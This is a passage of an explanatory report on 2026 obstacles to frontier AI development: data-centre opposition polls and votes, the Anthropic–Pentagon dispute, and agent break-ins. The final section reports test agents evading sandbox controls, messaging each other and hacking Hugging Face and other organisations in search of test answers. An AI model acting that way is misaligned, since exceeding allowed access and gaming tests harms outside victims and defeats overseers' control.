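Frontier developers use data centres, which are large warehouses full of computers, to train their models and answer users' requests. A data centre takes up a lot of land, a big one can draw as much electricity as a city, and many need large amounts of water for cooling. Although a language model may need no permit, the data centre that runs it does. County or town officials usually decide whether it can be built, and a utility has to agree to supply the power. Residents can speak at the hearings, sue, and vote the officials out.

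The company that deals with local residents is often not the AI developer that would use the data centre. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, so residents may not know whose models a proposed centre would run. Their objections still affect the AI developer, which has less computing power for its next model if the centre can't be built.

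### How opinion changed

Gallup first asked Americans about data centres in March 2026. According to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71 per cent opposed building data centres for AI in their local area, and 48 per cent were strongly opposed. The survey covered 1,000 adults (Alberto, 2026, *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data*). In the same survey, only 53 per cent opposed a nuclear power plant in their area. Opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63 per cent since Gallup began asking about them in 2001.

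Other pollsters have repeated their questions and found that opinion moved fast. In October 2025, 55 per cent of registered voters in Wisconsin thought the costs of large data centres outweighed the benefits. Four months later, 70 per cent did, in a survey of 818 voters by Marquette Law School (2026). The poll's director, Charles Franklin, called this one of the most sudden changes in the poll's 14 years, according to Marquette Today's *Insight from the Marquette Law School Poll goes beyond election contests* (2026).

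The October and February results are not fully comparable because only the October question mentioned that Microsoft had just dropped a Wisconsin project over local opposition. That reminder could have encouraged people to object, making the true rise larger than 15 points, or reassured them, making it smaller. But Marquette Law School's *Marquette Law Poll finds Crowley leading Tiffany among likely voters* (2026) shows that opposition still rose to 78 per cent by August, with the wording unchanged since February. Opposition rose most among Democrats, from 56 per cent in October to 94 per cent in August, while among Republicans it rose from 53 to 64 per cent.

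Virginia has more experience of data centres than any other state. In late March 2026, the Washington Post and George Mason University's Schar School polled 1,101 registered voters there. Only 35 per cent said they would be comfortable with a new data centre in their community, down from 69 per cent in 2023 (Halper, Clement and colleagues, *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers, voters have turned against*).

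National surveys show a similar fall over a shorter period. In March 2025, 51 per cent of registered voters supported building data centres in their local area and 26 per cent opposed it, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026). By April 2026, when the firm surveyed 2,702 voters online, about 25 per cent supported it and 65 per cent opposed it. About 74 per cent opposed building data centres on property near their own homes.

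The level of opposition that polls find depends on the question. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found 61 per cent opposed when it offered a neutral answer, which a quarter of people chose. Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* describes a July poll by Politico and Public First that found even less opposition. In that poll, 53 per cent of 2024 Kamala Harris voters and 33 per cent of Donald Trump voters opposed a centre within three miles of their home.

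Few people treat data centres as their main political concern. In Marquette's August survey, 67 per cent of Wisconsin voters favoured banning new data centre construction for at least a year, but only 5 per cent named data centres as their most important issue, while 43 per cent named inflation. Companies benefit less from this low priority in planning disputes than elsewhere, because a county board may have fewer than ten members, and a few hundred determined residents can fill its meetings and threaten its majority.

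### Three disputed sites

Loudoun County in northern Virginia has about 233 data centre buildings, which brought in roughly $1.2 billion in property tax in the 2026 fiscal year, some 39 per cent of the county's budget. Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Washington Post and others, describes opposition to Amazon's plan to add four more. Early in 2026 Amazon paid $427 million, about four times the assessed value, for a 122-acre university campus in Ashburn because the zoning seemed to allow data centres. It filed a site plan in late July. Residents widely opposed the plan, and county supervisor Juli Briskman promised to fight it at every step. By September the chair of the county board was meeting Amazon over a disagreement about what the zoning permitted.

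In October Amazon agreed never to build data centres on the land, to give the county 25 acres for an arts and recreation centre, and to pay $5 million into a housing fund. It will convert most of the campus to housing and other uses. Amazon still believed it had a legal case but settled to avoid an expensive lawsuit. The dispute ended less than three months after the site plan, and neither a court nor a public vote had to stop the project.

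Opponents of a much larger project in neighbouring Prince William County took years to win. The plan called for up to 37 data centres on 1,700 acres beside a Civil War battlefield. The county board approved the rezoning in December 2023, after a public hearing that lasted more than 24 hours. Residents sued, and in August 2025 a judge voided the approval because the county had not given proper notice of the hearing. Halper and colleagues report that the board stopped defending the rezoning in court in April 2026. The procedural ruling had given opponents time, and by then the politics of data centres in Virginia had changed.

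The community in Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began a few weeks later, according to Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026). The developer had sued the township, which then settled. This site has the clearest link to a frontier developer because it is part of Stargate, the building programme of OpenAI and its partners. Residents were still holding rallies against the data centre in December 2025, according to Common Dreams.

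Amazon and Saline Township each faced a lawsuit with an uncertain outcome, and each settled. Amazon had dozens of other places to build and a reason to stay on good terms with Loudoun County, where it has invested more than $63 billion since 2011. A small township has no such alternatives and may not be able to pay for years of litigation. Local consent therefore matters most where the local government can afford to defend a refusal in court.

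### What the trackers count

Two organisations publish most of the national figures. Data Center Watch, a project of the research firm 10a Labs, counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Heatmap Pro, the data service of Heatmap News, counts only those that developers cancelled after sustained local opposition. A third tracker, Relae, counts projects that have been stopped.

| Tracker | Period | Projects | Planned investment |
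|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch (blocked or delayed) | 2025 | at least 48 | $156 billion |
| | January to March 2026 | at least 75 | about $130 billion |
| | April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro (cancelled) | 2025 | at least 25 | not given |
| | January to September 2026 | not given | at least $260 billion |
| Relae (stopped) | July to September 2026 | 16 | not given |

The first-quarter figures come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), and the second-quarter figures from Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). The largest total comes from Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) reports Relae's count.

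Cancellations accelerated during 2026. About half of the $260 billion in cancelled projects counted by Heatmap Pro was cancelled between July and September, and about half of the projects that met local opposition that year were cancelled, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). The share was closer to a quarter in 2025, based on the count of nearly 100 contested projects that year in Heatmap News' *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash*.

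The sums of money are much less certain than the trend. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives $64 billion for investment halted in the third quarter, half of Heatmap Pro's figure. Only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their planned investment, so Heatmap Pro regards its own total as an undercount. Yet some of the cancelled proposals might have failed anyway for lack of power, customers or finance, and companies that withdraw for several reasons don't have to disclose which one was decisive.

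Heatmap News expected the largest technology companies to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026. The projects cancelled after local opposition were worth about a third of that, but the two figures are not directly comparable. A project's value covers several years of building and equipment, while the $800 billion is one year's spending and includes chips for existing centres.

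The 25 projects that Heatmap Pro recorded as cancelled in 2025 would have needed at least 4.7 gigawatts of electric power, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). BloombergNEF expects American data centres to need 106 gigawatts by 2035. Meta's agreement with a Louisiana utility for a single site, Hyperion, covers 7 gigawatts, more than all 25 cancelled projects combined.

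### Pauses and the November votes

Opposition affects the industry more when it produces a general rule. State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and members in 14 states proposed a statewide moratorium, or temporary ban, on new projects. In April, Maine's legislature passed a moratorium that would have banned new centres that draw more than 20 megawatts until the autumn of 2027. It never took effect. According to Data Center Watch, Maine was one House vote short of the first such ban in the country.

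New York then became the first state with a moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the largest type. Texas paused approvals for large centres in August. Both measures apply only to new projects. Texas's pause is more surprising because its Republican government is friendly to business and the state had been one of the industry's main alternatives to Virginia. Heatmap Pro's total leaves out some of the projects stalled by these two pauses. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) finds that state and local governments increasingly set limits before any developer has proposed a project, so companies lose the early period in which they could quietly win over a community.

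On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and backed new limits or requirements in 40, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota (The New Republic, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban*, 2026). Electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction were prominent concerns (Betz, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, 2026). The results somewhat overstate national opposition, since such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. But opponents won in very different places, often by wide margins.

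Many of the measures are narrower than an outright ban. Some last only 180 days. The most common type, particularly in the Midwest, caps a centre's power demand, usually at 25 megawatts. A small centre for local businesses could fit under that limit, but a site like Hyperion would need 280 times as much. One community in Kansas imposed a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

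Ohio had the most votes, and all 18 communities that voted there chose to restrict data centres, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities with ballot*. In Piqua, voters banned them by two to one. They also recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a data centre for Meta a year earlier. The recall may influence officials elsewhere more than the ban does, because it shows that they can lose office for approving a data centre.

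The ban may not stop Meta's project in Piqua. State laws often protect a project that already has its approvals, even if voters later change the rules.

### Does opposition slow frontier development?

A developer can use only as much computing power as its scarcest input allows. In a hypothetical case, a company has approved buildings for 10 gigawatts, electricity for 8 and chips for 7. If it loses 2 gigawatts of buildings to local opposition, it can still use all its chips. If it loses 4, it has room for only 6 gigawatts, and a seventh of its chips sit idle. Opposition therefore slows a developer only when it makes sites or power the scarcest input.

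Factors other than opposition were already delaying data centres before cancellations surged in 2026. In February the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that up to half of the data centre projects due to open worldwide that year could be late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Up to 11 gigawatts of that capacity showed no sign of construction, although a centre usually takes 12 to 18 months to build. The firm blamed limits on power and shortages of grid equipment as well as opposition. These causes also interact, because a developer that waits three years for a transformer gives opponents more time to organise, and a lawsuit can make it lose its place in the queue for a grid connection.

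Companies can avoid the grid by generating their own electricity. By mid-2026, about 55 gigawatts of generating capacity alongside data centres was in the early stages of construction in North America, according to S&P Global. John Ketchum, head of the utility NextEra Energy, told analysts in April that connecting a large user to the grid takes five to seven years in some parts of the country. On-site power also addresses the complaint that data centres raise other people's electricity bills.

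Generating power on site lets a developer avoid the queue for a grid connection, but a private power station needs land and gives neighbours a new grievance, especially if it burns gas. The gas turbines at Colossus 2, Elon Musk's data centre near Memphis, drew protests over air pollution across the border in Mississippi. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, Smartland Energy proposed a 150-megawatt gas plant to supply a future data centre next door. Nearly 77 per cent of voters approved a ban on data centres in the city.

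Developers can also move a project elsewhere. This worked well while opposition was confined to a few counties, but it is becoming harder. Data Center Watch (2026) counted 396 opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 in 49 states three months later. States can still make different choices from their neighbours, and somewhere in the United States will probably accept almost any project at some price. Moving takes time, though, and in a close race a six-month delay at one large site could matter more than the money.

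The AI models of 2026 ran in data centres that officials had approved years before, so the rapid progress that year does not show that cancellations do developers no harm. Proposals are most likely to fail at an early stage, and one cancelled in September 2026 could hardly have opened before late 2027. If local opposition does limit frontier development, the resulting shortage of data centres should appear in 2028 or later.

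Investors have so far shown little sign of withdrawing money from the largest companies. In May 2026 the credit-rating agency Moody's raised its estimate of their capital spending, Fortune reported, even as opponents were stopping projects at a record rate. A month later the investment firm Blackstone sold its stake in three data centres in northern Virginia amid local protests, less than three years after buying it. The timing suggests that opposition may have played a part, but investment firms also sell when they can make a good profit.

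Local opposition can benefit companies that already have data centres or approved sites, and raise costs for those that still need permits. The National Law Review's analysis, addressed to developers and investors, cites early market commentary that operating centres and fully approved sites are becoming more valuable because new limits protect them from competition. Lenders, however, have reason to ask for more protection before they finance a site that still needs local approval.

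### AI or the building?

A company can address objections to noise, water use and electricity bills by choosing a better site, paying for its own power lines, or compensating the neighbours, as President Trump urged developers to do in October. But no improvement to the data centre will satisfy residents who object to AI itself.

Most of the reasons people give for opposing data centres are about the buildings themselves rather than AI. When Gallup asked opponents in April to give their reasons in their own words, half mentioned excessive use of resources, including 18 per cent who mentioned water and 18 per cent who mentioned energy. About a fifth mentioned the effect on local life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned higher bills or other economic harm. Most of the remaining reasons were worries about AI itself. Change Research also found that mentioning AI in the question hardly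 changed local opposition, though this is weaker evidence than it looks, since many people must by now think of AI when they hear "data centre".

Opposition to local data centres rose from 49 to 61 per cent in four months, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), while the share of people who expected AI to harm the country did not change significantly. This is the best evidence that people object to the data centres themselves, and not only to AI. Frequent users of AI were much more hopeful about it than people who never used it, but they opposed a local data centre almost as often (60 per cent, compared with 64 per cent).

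Other results suggest that some of the opposition is to AI itself. In February, Marquette Law School asked Wisconsin voters to choose the two most important from a list of five drawbacks of data centres. Water use came first with 52 per cent, but 45 per cent chose the statement that AI "is not something we should develop", ahead of higher electricity prices at 35 per cent. A list can prompt people to choose an objection they would not have thought of, which may explain why AI ranked so much higher here than in Gallup's open question. Still, 79 per cent of voters who thought AI was developing too quickly said the costs of data centres outweighed the benefits, compared with 45 per cent of other voters.

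In an experiment, the National Security Institute at the University of Virginia randomly varied whether people considered a data centre, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear plant or a landfill. The institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people judged the other three on their own merits and drawbacks, but treated their judgement of a data centre as a verdict on the AI industry. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a correlation, but the interpretation is the institute's own.

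These findings are compatible if dislike of AI affects how much inconvenience people will tolerate. Someone may accept a noisy warehouse because it delivers things they want, but refuse an equally noisy data centre because they see no benefit in what it produces. Their opposition can grow without any change in their view of AI if somebody proposes a data centre nearby or their electricity bill goes up. In Loudoun County, 51 per cent of voters thought data centres were making their tax bills worse, although the county had cut its property tax rate by 30 per cent over a decade. The survey included only 160 people from the county, but it suggests that local benefits don't win much support from people who distrust the companies offering them.

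Neither explanation gives a careful developer much of an advantage. Testing a model more thoroughly before release does not reduce its data centre's noise or water use, and a 25-megawatt cap applies to every company. Opposition to one company's data centres spills over almost completely to any other company that still has to build. A developer that delayed construction out of caution would now meet more opposition than a competitor that built in 2024, and might have to rent data centre space from that competitor.

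## Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon dispute of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense use its model, Claude, for two purposes, and the government blacklisted the company. Within hours OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own agreement with the department. Unlike the neighbours of many data centres, the public could easily tell these two developers apart, and some ChatGPT users switched to Claude. The dispute is therefore one of the few real tests of whether customers reward a developer for restraint.

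### Two limits and a deadline

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in March 2025 under a policy written for government customers. In September it insisted on access to the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement. This account comes from Anthropic's later court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

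Others have described broader limits. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic also banned "lethal" or "kinetic" uses. In November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. He may have been describing the written terms, while the petition described Anthropic's last offer. According to PPC Land, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company already supported about 98 to 99 per cent of potential applications, but that figure doesn't measure how much the rest mattered to the military.

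Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5.01 p.m. on 27 February to remove the two limits. If it refused, the Pentagon would stop using Claude and penalise the company under national security powers, according to ASIS's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*. DW (2026) reported that officials also threatened to compel Anthropic to comply under a Cold War law.

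Amodei refused a day before the deadline. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) stressed how much Anthropic already did for the military, including being the first frontier developer on its classified networks. He objected to mass surveillance as incompatible with democratic values. He also argued that current AI is too unreliable to control autonomous weapons, an objection that better technology could in principle remove.

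President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The formal notices followed on 4 March.

### OpenAI's agreement

On the night of the deadline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to put the company's models on the Pentagon's classified networks. He said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, which sounded much like what Anthropic had wanted. But the wording OpenAI published allowed the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes. It ruled out autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy required human control, and the Pentagon can change its policy. After criticism, Altman conceded that the deal had looked opportunistic, and OpenAI added more explicit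 language against domestic surveillance.

In July OpenAI published principles under which its Pentagon contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance or the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also quotes OpenAI's view that companies should help inform decisions about military AI, "not make them alone". By then it was hard for an outsider to tell OpenAI's stated limits from Anthropic's. The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic was largely about who had the final say when a lawful order conflicted with a company's rule.

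### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can be a risk | An adversary that may sabotage or subvert government systems | Any person able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology's operation |
| Decision | Unlawful (August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
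| Late November 2026 | Still in effect | Anthropic is seeking a rehearing |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the first designation and Trump's order to the agencies on 26 March (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). Her preliminary order covered 17 agencies, and in it she found that the government's stated reasons were probably a pretext for retaliation (Breaking Defense, 2026). In August she ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. She found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" and had no good reason to think the company would sabotage its own model.

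The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant under this law. They also rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

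The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but it doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, and on 18 November the administration urged it to refuse, as Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports. Anthropic has a reasonable chance of getting a rehearing. The full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

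The Pentagon could replace Claude, but doing so took months. It used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed. In September it was still preparing to move its classified work to other models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### The case against Anthropic

Anthropic's critics appeal to democratic accountability. Nobody elected Amodei, whereas voters elect the President who appoints the defence secretary, and Congress and the courts can check both. S&P Global reports that the Pentagon argued it could not let a private company dictate how it used its tools in a national security emergency. Frazier's complaint that no formal democratic oversight shaped the developers' value documents supports the critics' argument. If a company's rules for its model lack legitimacy, it is hard to see why they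 should override a lawful order.

The critics also doubt that a model with built-in limits is reliable. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article that supports the Pentagon, says court records describe Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic built a special version, Claude Gov, to handle more of this work. But the critics argue that a commander can't plan around a tool that may refuse, even rarely. Michael made a similar point in November about the department's contractors. Many of them develop weapons, so a model they can't use for that is of little use to them.

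Anthropic's own warnings about the threats from frontier models gave its opponents another argument. A think tank aligned with Trump cited them when it asked the court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Such warnings make it harder to argue that the government should defer to the company that issues them.

Amodei accepted much of the first argument, saying in his statement that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He replied that the law had not caught up with AI, so some surveillance could be lawful and still threaten democracy. For example, the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

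The critics have a strong case for ending the contract. A government that cannot accept a supplier's conditions should buy from someone else, and OpenAI was willing to sell. Their case for blacklisting Anthropic, which also stopped other companies from using Claude in their Pentagon work, is weaker. Anthropic argues in its petition that the Washington ruling turns a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach "every government contractor". If so, any supplier that openly sets a limit risks the same penalty.

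### Downloads, deletions and a boycott

Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American App Store on 28 February, the day after the deadline. The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that American downloads of Claude rose 51 per cent that day, while downloads of ChatGPT fell 13 per cent. Deletions of the ChatGPT app rose 295 per cent from the day before.

Those figures show that many people reacted, but they make the reaction look larger than it was. A 295 per cent rise means that deletions nearly quadrupled. If one user in 10,000 deletes the app on an ordinary day, about four in 10,000 would have done so on 28 February. App Store rankings depend heavily on recent downloads, so an app can overtake a competitor that has many times more users. Claude was also rising in the rankings before the dispute, from outside the top 100 at the end of January to the top 20 for much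 of February, helped by a Super Bowl advertisement that mocked plans to put advertising in ChatGPT.

QuitGPT, a campaign to get people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, also began before the dispute. Its early grievances included OpenAI president Greg Brockman's large donation to a pro-Trump political fund. The Pentagon agreement made the campaign much bigger, and in early March its organisers claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken part. That figure included people who signed up or shared the campaign's messages as well as those who cancelled. OpenAI had about 900 million weekly users at the time, so even if every participant had left, it would have lost about one user in 600.

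Elon Musk's company xAI faced no boycott of similar size, even though it had accepted the Pentagon's demand to allow all lawful uses of its AI a few days earlier. OpenAI had more customers to lose, and it had signed just as the government was punishing its competitor Anthropic. Like Shell in the Brent Spar affair, OpenAI took most of the blame for something another company had also done.

Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees also objected, signing an open letter that asked their companies to hold to the same two limits as Anthropic. OpenAI's head of robotics resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI changed some of the wording but kept the contract. In 2018, by contrast, Google employees got the company to leave Project Maven.

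There is little sign that OpenAI suffered for long. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi writes that by the third quarter Anthropic was struggling relative to OpenAI and others. He blames unpopular Claude models and an impressive new OpenAI model, among other causes. He is describing the companies' overall business, so some of the people who left ChatGPT in March may still have stayed away.

### Where the revenue came from

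Anthropic's run rate, its recent revenue projected over a full year, rose from $14 billion in February 2026 to more than $30 billion in April. The refusal came between those dates, but the timing alone doesn't show that refusing on principle increased revenue.

New subscribers alone are very unlikely to have added $16 billion to the run rate. Claude's standard subscription costs $20 a month, or $240 a year, so an increase of that size would have required about 67 million new subscribers. If all 1.5 million people claimed by QuitGPT had bought a subscription, they would have added $360 million, about 2 per cent of the increase.

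Businesses provided most of Anthropic's revenue. In the first half of 2026, 74 per cent came from more than 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 a year (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO*, 2026). In the documents it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic attributes its growth to demand for its models, adoption by businesses, and products such as Claude Code, which writes software, and Claude Cowork, which does other office tasks (The Tribune, *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*, 2026).

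The same filing gives net revenue retention of about 900 per cent at the end of September, which means existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Those customers had chosen Anthropic before the dispute began, so the dispute can't have attracted them. It could have made some of them more loyal, but loyalty is unlikely to explain a ninefold increase in spending.

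Third-quarter revenue is further evidence against the claim that customers were paying mainly for Anthropic's principles. Revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Quarterly growth fell from 147 to 45 per cent, although Anthropic was still in court defending the same two limits. If the claim were true, weaker models should not have slowed growth so much.

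### What the blacklisting cost

Government contracts provide less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. That would be at most $163 million in the first half of 2026, or about $326 million over a year. This is close to the $360 million from the most generous estimate of the boycott, so the direct gain and loss may have roughly cancelled out.

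The indirect loss could be much larger. Anthropic told the court in March that business partners were rethinking their contracts, according to Axios' *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic* (2026). Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company has since put the cost at billions of dollars in missed business. No court has confirmed that estimate, and a company suing over a blacklisting has a reason to overstate the harm. But if the estimate is even roughly right, the refusal cost Anthropic several times more than the boycott could have brought in.

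The federal government can also hurt a developer without cancelling a contract. In June the Commerce Department put worldwide export restrictions on Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched the models off for every customer to be sure of complying. The department later lifted the restrictions. Nothing shows that they were connected to the Pentagon dispute, but Anthropic mentions both in its prospectus when it warns investors about the government. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, also reports that the Pentagon is among the listed risks.

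Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion from investors when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, the most any company had ever raised in a listing. The shares sold at $83 and closed the first day at $97.17. The next morning, Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk, while the shares traded at around $87, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The shares had already fallen far from the first day's high of $115.10, so his remarks can't explain most of the drop.

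Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon, which was a small customer. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Its founders are also hard to overrule. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a special share that gives them 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. Prometheus, the careful company in Contrary Sim, had neither advantage. Refusing would have been far more expensive for a start-up that earned half its income from the Pentagon.

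### Which kind of restraint people notice

Two days before Amodei refused Hegseth's demand, Anthropic loosened a different limit on itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for its models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It reasoned that if a careful developer stopped alone, it would leave the frontier to less careful ones.

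AI specialists noticed the change, and some criticised it sharply, but it did not lead to a visible wave of cancellations. Four days later Claude was at the top of the App Store. Many of the new users had probably never heard of the policy, and others may have known but cared more about surveillance.

The refusal drew more attention because anyone can picture a weapon that kills without a human decision or a government that watches everybody. It also involved a deadline, a powerful opponent and an immediate penalty. The pause pledge depended on technical judgements about safeguards, which outsiders could hardly check, and nothing visible happened when Anthropic dropped it. As in the example of the two firms, customers can't reward or punish a company for a decision they never hear about.

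The public may have rewarded Anthropic more for defying the Trump administration than for its restraint. Many people who dislike Trump would have enjoyed seeing any company defy him, and QuitGPT was attacking OpenAI's ties to him before the Pentagon's deadline. If Hegseth had quietly accepted the two limits, few people would have known about them. Supporters of the administration could see the refusal as a reason to distrust Anthropic. The App Store figures don't distinguish approval of the limits from dislike of Trump.

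Customers rewarded a decision that did nothing to slow the race. The two limits restricted what one customer could do with Claude, while the pause pledge concerned how fast Anthropic would build more capable models. Any revenue from new subscribers helped pay for the computing power to build those models. A developer that wanted public credit for caution would learn from this to take a stand on how others use its models and say little about the pace of its own research.

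Anthropic took a similar position on speed in its share filing. As thezvi reads the filing, the company will accept outside evaluators but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. Nevertheless, on 30 November, after agent break-ins and training pauses elsewhere in the industry, Amodei announced that Anthropic would spend six extra weeks on each new model before large-scale training. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) reports that the measure runs until January, when the company will decide whether to extend it. Customers are most likely to notice the delay if a competitor releases a better model first.

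## The agent break-ins of 2026 and the training pauses that followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An agent is an AI system that carries out a long series of actions without a person directing each one. Anthropic then discovered that its own models had broken into real organisations during tests, and OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training. Public distrust might produce similar slowdowns, but several of these pauses began before the public knew that anything had gone wrong.

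### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a site where programmers share AI models, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agent had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. On 21 July, OpenAI said the attack had come from its own models.

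OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill that was supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks got around the controls, exchanged messages with one another and searched other companies' systems for answers. At Hugging Face they obtained login details and a limited amount of private data. Most of them already had the correct answer, so the attack did not improve their scores. A few agents refused to take part.

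OpenAI admitted that it had missed chances to prevent this. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know the extent of this activity. They fixed the problems they could see and restarted the tests. OpenAI already monitored much of its training for misbehaviour, but not these tests. It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents also reached four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

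### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into three real organisations, beginning in April. The tests were supposed to be sealed simulations, but Anthropic and an outside partner had misunderstood each other and left them connected to the internet.

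One model took login details and reached several hundred rows of a company's data. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. A third attacked a company but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins.

Anthropic first said these incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models' written reasoning described the targets as part of a simulation. It withdrew that claim in a later assessment, after rerunning the malicious software case with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, and Anthropic now blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. In one simulated version of the test, the same model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared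 with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic also found a fourth break-in, from January, that its first search had missed.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate case on 4 August. During one of its tests, an Anthropic model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. This time the testers had given it internet access on purpose.

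### Prompt and late disclosure

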